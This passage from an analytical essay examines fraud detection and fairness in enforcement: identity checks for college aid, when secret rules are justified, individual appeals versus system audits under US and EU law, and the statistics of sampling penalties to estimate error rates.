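California's colleges considered a cruder way to raise the cost of fraud, an application fee of up to $10. Mai reports 1.2 million fraudulent applications in 2024 and losses of at least $11.1 million, or about $9 per fraudulent application. A $10 fee would have made the average fake application unprofitable, but the more skilful fraudsters earn far more than the average and could have paid with stolen cards. If a third of applications were fake, honest people sent about 2.4 million that year and would have paid $24 million, more than twice the reported losses. Refunding the fee to students who attend would have returned most of that money. The Chancellor's Office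 has stopped pursuing the idea because fraud has declined.

The colleges' governing board voted in 2025 to verify every student's identity. By May 2026 only about half of students were going through the check, which was due to become mandatory on 1 July. One reason for the delay was that the main service, ID.me, doesn't accept people under 18, a growing group at the colleges. Students with a driving licence and a suitable phone can also use the state's digital licence.

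A vendor-sponsored article in Industry Insider acknowledges that young applicants may be hard to verify because they have short credit histories. Homeless students may have no address or have lost their papers. The Los Angeles district let them apply without an address, and soon received thousands of applications from people who claimed to be homeless. Its deputy chancellor concluded that the district couldn't leave "the back door open".

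Closing the exemption protects the budget but excludes the students it was meant to help. A better response would be to accept other evidence in place of the missing document instead of waiving the requirement. A shelter, school counsellor or social worker could confirm that they know the applicant, or staff could meet the applicant. This takes more work than a waiver, but an operator would have difficulty obtaining thousands of such confirmations.

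#### Checking everyone or only suspects

San Diego's colleges ask for proof of identity only from students they have flagged. If one genuine student in 50 couldn't complete the check, checking everyone at City College would block roughly 500 genuine students. Checking only the 2,459 flagged students would block about five of the estimated 260 genuine students among them.

The real difference is probably smaller, because the errors of the two systems may be correlated. A student who has no fixed address and borrows a relative's phone is more likely both to be flagged and to fail the check. Checking only suspects also misses fraudsters who look ordinary enough that the detector doesn't flag them. For a small benefit payment, checking only suspects seems preferable. Checking everyone is easier to justify just before a large payment, when the loss from a missed fake is greatest.

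No check is conclusive. Some fraudsters have used software to change their faces on video calls, and officials believe that a few got through. In San Diego, a student's face matched a valid-looking identity card, but staff noticed logins that seemed to jump between Kenya and Virginia. Such a jump justifies further questions but doesn't prove fraud, because ordinary privacy software can also cause it. Identity checks also cannot stop people who use their own names, and the Chancellor's Office describes rings that recruit real people to enrol in return for a share of the aid.

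#### Software that acts for a real person

Many identity checks test whether a human is present, for example by asking the user to move their head in front of a camera. These checks can wrongly exclude people who use AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks for them. A student with a disability might have an agent fill in an application form. The agent may look like part of a fraud ring if it types unusually fast, connects from a data centre and gives answers worded like those in thousands of other applications.

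The college needs to know that a real person authorised the application and will take responsibility for it, even if an agent typed the answers. The student could pass the identity check once and then give the agent a limited, revocable permission to act, which the agent would present to the college. A limit on applications per verified person would still stop one operator from submitting thousands. The student should have to appear in person only for steps where presence matters, such as an exam. The permission can be stolen like any other credential, so the college would also need a quick way to cancel it and undo what a thief did with it.

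### Secret rules and the need for reasons

Enforcers often refuse to explain a penalty because violators could use the explanation to avoid the next one. In the example of the two thresholds, an operator who knew exactly which signals raised a score would spend money disguising only those, so each disguise would be cheaper. Hardt and colleagues accept that secrecy may sometimes be necessary for good performance, but they say it "is not a robust solution" because information leaks and outsiders can learn about a rule from its decisions.

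Secrecy also works least well against the violators who do the most damage. An operator who submits 1,000 applications can compare 1,000 decisions, so withholding reasons leaves a genuine student, who sees only one decision, with much less information than the operator.

Ghalme, Nair and colleagues (2021), in *Strategic Classification in the Dark*, examined what happens when people have to guess a hidden rule. They define the price of opacity as the extra error that secrecy causes. Let f be the institution's rule and g what people believe the rule to be:

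price of opacity = error when people respond to g − error when people respond to f

Suppose a bank lends to people with a score of at least 60 but keeps that threshold secret. A reliable borrower with a score of 52 could easily raise it to 60, but she infers from her friends' experience that 57 is enough and stops there. The bank rejects her, along with everyone else who made the same guess. Because people tend to do only as much as they think necessary, a small error about the threshold can lead to many wrong rejections. In experiments with real loan data, Ghalme and colleagues found that secrecy could greatly increase errors and disproportionately harm people with few social connections, who have fewer examples to learn from.

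The price of opacity can also be negative, meaning that secrecy makes the institution more accurate. The lending model only partly fits fraud detection. A borrower can improve her score by repaying debts, while a genuine student has no reason to change anything until the college accuses her. At that point she needs to know what she has to answer, though she didn't need to know the rule beforehand.

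An enforcer can usually tell her that without publishing the rule. If the only doubt is about identity, the college can tell her that it couldn't confirm who she is and list the documents or people that would settle it. This tells an operator almost nothing about how to evade the check. An accusation of misconduct requires more detail, because nobody can rebut "suspicious activity". The college should then give her the main facts, for example that 40 applications used the same bank account as hers, but withhold the weights, the threshold and the other signals. She might reply that the account belongs to a hostel where she lives.

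Revealing the shared bank account helps a violator, who now knows to use separate ones. How much it helps depends on how hard the change is to make. Opening 40 bank accounts is expensive and leaves a trail, so the college loses little by mentioning the shared one. If the signal is easy to change, such as the timing of a form, secrecy is more valuable, but the signal is also weaker evidence and shouldn't support a severe penalty alone. When a case depends on facts that the enforcer can't reveal, an independent reviewer should see all of them and the accused should get at least a summary.

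A method can be public while one detail stays secret, as with the phrases ICML planted in each paper to trap reviewers. Making ICML's method public probably helped some violators escape, but it also let outsiders check the error calculation.

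## Individual hearings or audits of the whole system

A college that tells a flagged student about a shared bank account gives her a way to clear her name, but it doesn't learn how many other students its software has wrongly flagged. Legal scholars disagree about which of these problems the law should address first. Some want each accused person to have stronger rights to notice, reasons and a chance to contest the decision. Others think nobody can govern millions of decisions by reviewing them one at a time, and that regulators should examine how enforcers design and test their systems.

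### The case for individual rights

In 2008, the law professor Danielle Citron argued in *Technological Due Process* that American government agencies were letting software decide cases without the usual safeguards. She wanted every system to keep an audit trail, a record of the facts and rules behind each step of a decision, because an agency without one can't tell people why it cut their benefits. She also wanted agencies to train hearing officers to expect software errors and require them to explain in detail why they had relied on the software's output.

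*The Right to Contest AI* (Kaminski and Urban, 2021) proposes a right to challenge AI decisions, including those made by private companies. The best argument for such a right is that accused people have information the system lacks. A family knows it never took the flight, and a hacked user knows a stranger wrote the posts. The accused also have the strongest motive to find the mistake. Someone who loses a livelihood over a false accusation deserves an answer, even if the system is right in 99 cases out of 100.

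One of the schemes that Kaminski and Urban studied, the US Fair Credit Billing Act, gives customers a right like this against private companies. A credit card customer who disputes a charge in writing within 60 days can withhold the money while the card company investigates. The company must finish within two billing cycles and never take more than 90 days. It has a reason to be quick because it goes without the disputed money in the meantime.

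The Santa Clara Principles, which civil society groups published in 2018 and expanded in 2021, are the best-known list of individual rights in content moderation. Under the principles, a notice should name the specific rule and explain how the company detected the violation. Someone who took no part in the first decision should review the appeal, consider new information and give reasons. Companies should also consider faster appeals for urgent material, such as political posts during an election. Meta is one of twelve major companies that have endorsed the principles, but Jasmine Ault never learned which rule her Facebook account had supposedly broken.

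### The case for regulating the system

In *Content Moderation as Systems Thinking*, Douek (2022) makes the main opposing argument, that individual review at this scale produces "accountability theatre rather than actual accountability". The most important choices come before any single case, when a platform decides what its software looks for, where to set the threshold and which kind of mistake it would rather make.

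Early in the pandemic, Facebook banned advertisements for masks, and its software also removed posts by volunteers who were sewing them. An appeal could restore one volunteer's post but couldn't settle whether Facebook should let through more counterfeit masks to spare the volunteers, because that choice affects thousands of posts. Douek gave this example in an interview with Hendrix (2022) on *The Sunday Show* and estimated that Facebook had made some 300,000 removal decisions since the interview began.

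Appeals also give a platform a skewed picture of its mistakes. Douek pointed out that the Oversight Board received 20 times as many appeals from people who had lost their own content as from people who wanted someone else's removed. Facebook probably didn't wrongly remove posts 20 times as often as it wrongly left them up. A platform that learns mainly from appeals will therefore work on its false positives and neglect the violations it misses.

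Appeals can increase the number of mistakes, according to Psyche's *What should you do when a machine's decision does you wrong*. Its example is a grading system in which mostly wealthy parents object to low grades that their children deserved, and fallible reviewers give in. Suppose a system gets 20 of 1,000 cases wrong. If appeals reverse ten of those errors but also 30 correct decisions, the number of wrong decisions rises to 40.

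Douek would rather have platforms publish annual plans for enforcing their rules, report on how well they followed those plans and submit to audits. She would also separate the staff who enforce the rules from those who pursue growth or lobby governments. If lobbyists can't interfere with enforcement, users don't need to discover interference and appeal against it.

### Can audits replace hearings?

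In *Of Systems Thinking and Straw Men* (2023), Klonick agrees with much of Douek's diagnosis but objects to presenting the remedies as alternatives. Individual decisions are part of the system, so a regulator who ignores them can't understand the whole. A company could also learn to pass audits without making fewer mistakes. Klonick cites Ethan Bernstein's finding that closer observation of factory workers could lead them to hide more of what they did.

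Douek would let a government agency oversee the "quality" of content moderation, a term with no settled definition. Klonick's most serious worry is that officials could use this power to push platforms into removing lawful speech they dislike. This is a good reason to keep a regulator away from the content of speech rules, but it applies much less to an auditor who checks whether banned accounts belonged to a proxy network or whether rejected students were fake, because those are questions of fact.

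A single complaint can also expose a flaw that affects thousands of people. The Oversight Board's *Content Moderation in a New Era for AI and Automation* describes an Instagram picture showing symptoms of breast cancer. Meta's rules allowed nudity for medical purposes, but its software removed the post despite the words "Breast Cancer" at the top in Portuguese. The Board told Meta to improve how its software reads text in images. In 30 days in early 2023, the improvements helped send 2,500 more posts to human reviewers instead of straight to removal. Some of those posts may have broken the rules, so this isn't a count of corrected mistakes. The complaint helped other users because the Board asked why the mistake had happened, while most appeals staff only decide whether to restore the post.

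Citron explains that ordinary hearings seldom examine the software because, under the cost-benefit test from *Mathews v. Eldridge*, hiring an expert to do so looks too expensive for any one case. In Colorado, a programming error applied illegal income and asset limits to breast cancer patients on Medicaid, the public health insurance programme. Suppose an examination costs $50,000 and each patient stands to lose $2,000 (these figures are invented). A hearing officer who considers only one patient will refuse to pay for it. But if the same error affects 1,000 patients, it threatens $2 million in benefits, and the examination is worth its cost. Citron would include those other patients in the calculation. She would also have agencies test their software on made-up cases with known answers, before launch and whenever the rules change.

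She therefore supports both remedies, and so do most of the others. Kaminski and Urban want a right to contest as well as regulation of the system. The Santa Clara Principles ask companies to publish accuracy rates and encourage outside audits. *The Scored Society* (Citron and Pasquale, 2014) argues that regulators should test scoring systems and that individuals should be able to challenge their scores. Even Douek accepts that an individual error can be an early sign of a wider failure. The remaining dispute is mostly about where lawmakers and companies should put their effort.

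The choice between hearings and audits should depend on the kind of error. If mistakes are scattered and only the accused can explain them, hearings will find more of them than audits will. If the mistakes share a cause, such as a bad threshold or a software bug, an audit can find it and the enforcer can correct every affected case at once. *Impacted Stakeholder Participation in AI and Data Governance* calls for a remedy between the two, recognising group rights to contest AI systems. Such a right would suit users banned because of the same bug, since one successful challenge could lift all their bans.

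### Private enforcers and the US Constitution

The Fifth and Fourteenth Amendments forbid American governments from taking a person's life, liberty or property without due process, but they generally don't apply to private companies. In *Manhattan Community Access Corp. v. Halleck* (2019), the Supreme Court held that a private non-profit running New York's public-access television channels was not part of the government, even though the city had chosen it to run them. A federal appeals court reached the same conclusion about YouTube in 2020. A user whom YouTube bans without a hearing therefore normally has no constitutional claim, but may have one if the government forced the company's decision or took part in it.

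*Challenging the Machine* (Landau, Dempsey and colleagues, 2024) notes that the Constitution often requires a way to contest government decisions. Public bodies can't avoid this duty by buying software from a private vendor. California's community colleges are public, so a real student who loses financial aid over a false fraud flag may have a constitutional claim that a banned Claude user lacks.

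The Constitution does not give a banned user a hearing, but Congress and the states can pass laws that require companies to follow certain procedures, as the credit card law does. The First Amendment limits such laws for platforms that host speech, and it may restrict one that gives banned users a hearing. *First Amendment Governance* discusses *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), in which platforms challenged Florida and Texas laws that regulated content moderation and required platforms to explain removals to the affected users. The Supreme Court sent the cases back to the lower courts without a final ruling, but it treated a platform's selection of posts for its main feeds as expression. It also told those courts to ask whether the duty to explain would burden that expression too much.

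### Automated decisions under EU data protection law

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers private companies directly. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. A company may still make such a decision if a contract requires it, the person has given explicit consent or a law authorises it. If the decision relies on a contract or consent, the person can demand human intervention, state their view and contest the decision.

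The EU's Court of Justice widened this protection in 2023 in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency that calculates the probability that people will repay their debts. SCHUFA argued that banks made the decisions and it only supplied a score. The court ruled that producing the score is an automated decision if the bank relies heavily on it. The same reasoning could apply to companies that sell detectors. If a service cuts off a musician's income whenever a vendor's score passes a threshold, the vendor may be making the decision.

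In 2025 the court ruled on the case of an Austrian customer who was refused a mobile phone contract worth about €10 a month because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria found her credit insufficient. The court held that she was entitled to an intelligible account of the procedure and principles that Dun & Bradstreet had actually applied to her data. Giving her a complex formula would not be enough, but telling her how different data would have changed the result might help. If a company claims that the explanation would reveal trade secrets, it must give the information to a court or data protection authority, which decides how much the person may see. A ban notice that cites only "suspicious activity" would probably fall short of this standard where Article 22 applies.

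Article 22 of the GDPR doesn't apply if a person has real influence over the decision, which tempts companies to add a token reviewer. In 2023 an Amsterdam appeals court rejected Uber's defence that people were involved in its decisions to deactivate drivers over alleged fraud, finding their involvement little more than symbolic. Turki (2026), in *Geplante Änderungen der DSGVO*, notes that the drivers also relied on their GDPR right to access their own data.

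These rules may soon change. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package that, as Rijo (2026), in *Explaining Digital Omnibus*, sets out, would amend the GDPR and several other digital laws. Under the proposal, a company could rely on the contract exception even when a human could have made the same decision. The rights to human intervention and to contest would remain. Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced on 21 October that the member states had agreed on a negotiating position. White, in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*, reported that talks with the other EU institutions would follow, and Turki still described the GDPR changes as planned in mid-November. The existing Article 22 therefore still applies. (The simpler AI rules that the Council approved in June 2026 are a separate law.)

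### Error rates and audits under the Digital Services Act

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) provides for individual appeals and also regulates whole systems. Under Article 15, all but the smallest online services must publish a report on their content moderation at least once a year. If they use automated tools, the report must include indicators of the tools' accuracy and possible rate of error. Platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must break these indicators down by official EU language, so that a good overall average doesn't hide poor accuracy in a language such as Maltese.

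Article 37 also requires these very large platforms to pay for an independent audit every year. The auditor can't audit the same platform for more than ten years in a row or accept a fee that depends on the result. The audit examines whether the platform fulfils its duties under the Act, so an auditor could confirm that the platform runs an appeals system and publishes the required figures, but not establish how many of its penalties were correct.

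Companies have had to use a common template since the reports published in early 2026, but their error rates are comparable only if they calculate them in the same way, and Article 15 doesn't prescribe a method. Anthropic says in the February overview of its report that the format doesn't always suit a service like Claude.ai. The report covers only the Claude.ai features that fall under the Act, from May to December 2025. Comparing it with a social network's report could mean comparing different activities as well as error rates calculated in different ways.

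The figures that companies publish elsewhere show how much the definition matters.

| Service | Published or implied error figure | What it is a share of |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook, mid-2026 | about 9% | Content removals |
| Instagram, mid-2026 | about 8% | Content removals |
| Claude, first half of 2026 | 10.6% | Appeals against bans |
| Deezer, July 2026 | less than 0.01% | Human-made tracks |

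Only the Facebook and Instagram figures are reasonably comparable, because Meta measures both in the same way, though the share of spam among the removals still affects the comparison. Claude's figure is a reversal rate and Deezer's is a false-positive rate, so neither measures the share of penalties that were wrong. The table can't show whether Deezer's detector is the most accurate of these systems, though it may well be.

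A regulator could fix much of this by requiring each service to report the share of penalties that were wrong, the share of innocent cases penalised and the share of violations missed. Each figure should come with its sample size and a description of who reviewed the sample.

### Who is owed a hearing when the account is a bot

The person or firm behind a bot may have a livelihood to lose and an account of events to give, though the bot itself has neither. A town might run a bot that posts flood warnings, and a small business might connect its customers to Claude through software that sends thousands of requests an hour. If an enforcer bans the bot or the software by mistake, it owes the town or the business notice and reasons. In EU law, Article 22 of the GDPR protects only human beings, while the DSA's appeal rights also cover companies that use a platform.

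In *Response to Meta's Account Disabling Policies Under Oversight Board Review*, Skeadas, Ferentinos and colleagues propose mandatory human review before a permanent ban, but only for "established, human-administered accounts". They reason that one person can create hundreds of accounts per second with a script, while reviewing an account takes expensive human work. Platforms may therefore have to penalise automated accounts in bulk. They are right that individual review is expensive. At ten minutes each, reviewing the 5,380 accounts that Moonshot used to reach Claude would have taken almost 900 hours.

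Their test has two weaknesses. A new user may be genuine but not yet established. And a person whom the detector misclassifies would lose the procedure that could correct the mistake, as with the DSA's exception for bulk spam.

A platform could avoid this by suspending suspected bots in bulk, then giving a hearing to anyone who takes responsibility for an account. If one operator claims 5,000 accounts, a single hearing can deal with the whole network. If the operator pretends to be 5,000 people, each of them has to pass an identity check, whereas a person whom the software mistook for a bot has to pass only one. Some users, such as dissidents, have good reasons to stay anonymous, and the platform could let them prove control of an old email address or phone number instead.

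The hearing should also cover whether the automation broke the rules and whether the operator was responsible for it, since proof that the account was automated doesn't settle either question. An operator may admit that software ran the account but argue that the rules allowed it, or that a thief used the company's access key.

### Auditing a sample of penalties

Suppose a platform banned 200,000 accounts in three months. To estimate how many of the bans were correct, an auditor draws 1,000 at random from the complete list, including bans that nobody appealed and bans that the platform has since reversed. If the platform removed the reversed bans first, the auditor would undercount the mistaken ones.

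Trained reviewers then decide each case from the evidence. To limit automation bias, they don't see the software's score or verdict. The auditor mixes in accounts the platform didn't ban, so reviewers can't assume every case ended in a penalty. As in Meta's samples, two reviewers can judge each case, with a third to settle disagreements.

Suppose the reviewers agree with 930 of the 1,000 bans. The estimated precision, p, is 93%. Another random sample would give a slightly different result, so the auditor should publish a 95% confidence interval, a range calculated by a method that captures the true value in about 95% of samples. For a sample of n cases, a simple formula is:

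p ± 1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) / n)

With p = 0.93 and n = 1,000, the interval runs from 91.4% to 94.6%, which means that between about 10,800 and 17,200 of the 200,000 bans were wrongful. A platform with 2 million bans would need hardly any more reviews to get an equally narrow interval, because precision depends almost entirely on the sample size. Cost is therefore a poor reason for a large company to skip this audit.

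#### How many cases are needed to find a 1% error

If 1% of bans are wrong, a sample of n bans has a 0.99^n chance of containing no wrongful ban. A sample therefore needs 299 bans to have a 95% chance of containing at least one wrongful ban, and measuring the error rate takes many more.

| Aim, if 1% of bans are wrong | Sample needed |
|---|---|
| A 95% chance of finding at least one wrongful ban | 299 |
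| An estimate within about half a percentage point | about 1,520 |
| An estimate within about 0.2 percentage points | about 9,510 |

An audit also needs a large sample to estimate error rates for small groups. If only 30 of the 1,000 sampled bans concern Danish speakers and all 30 look correct, the true error rate for that group could still be almost 10%. The auditor should draw a separate, larger sample of bans on Danish speakers, then weight it by the group's actual share of all bans when calculating the overall error rate.

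At error rates this low, the reviewers' own mistakes matter too. If they wrongly reject 2% of correct bans, a flawless system will appear to have an error rate of 2%. The auditor can measure the reviewers' error rate by adding cases whose answers she knows, such as accounts she opened herself.

Reviewers can also repeat the system's mistakes if they see only the platform's records. An audit of HMRC's travel matches that relied on the same flight data would have confirmed many wrongful suspensions. The auditor should therefore choose perhaps 200 of the sampled cases at random and ask the account holders for their side. Many won't reply, but the replies will show how often the accused have evidence that the records lack, so hearings can make an audit more accurate.

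#### Why misses need a separate sample

A sample of banned accounts can't include violators the platform failed to ban, so to estimate recall, the auditor also has to examine some of the 10 million accounts that stayed open. If only 0.1% of those accounts break the rules, there are 10,000 violators among them, but a random sample of 1,000 has a 37% chance of containing none.

An auditor can search more efficiently by using the software's scores to divide the open accounts into groups, as long as the reviewers still don't see the scores. Suppose 500,000 accounts scored just below the threshold and 9.5 million scored much lower. She samples 1,000 from each group and finds 15 violators in the first and none in the second. The first group probably contains about 7,500 missed violators. The second could still contain as many as 28,000, because even a tiny rate among 9.5 million accounts amounts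 to thousands of violators.

The platform correctly banned an estimated 186,000 accounts, so its recall could be anywhere from about 84% to 96%, even before allowing for chance in the other estimates. Most of that uncertainty comes from the accounts that look ordinary to the software. An auditor who checked only the near misses would overlook the violators who had learned best how to disguise their accounts, because those accounts will be among the ordinary-looking ones.
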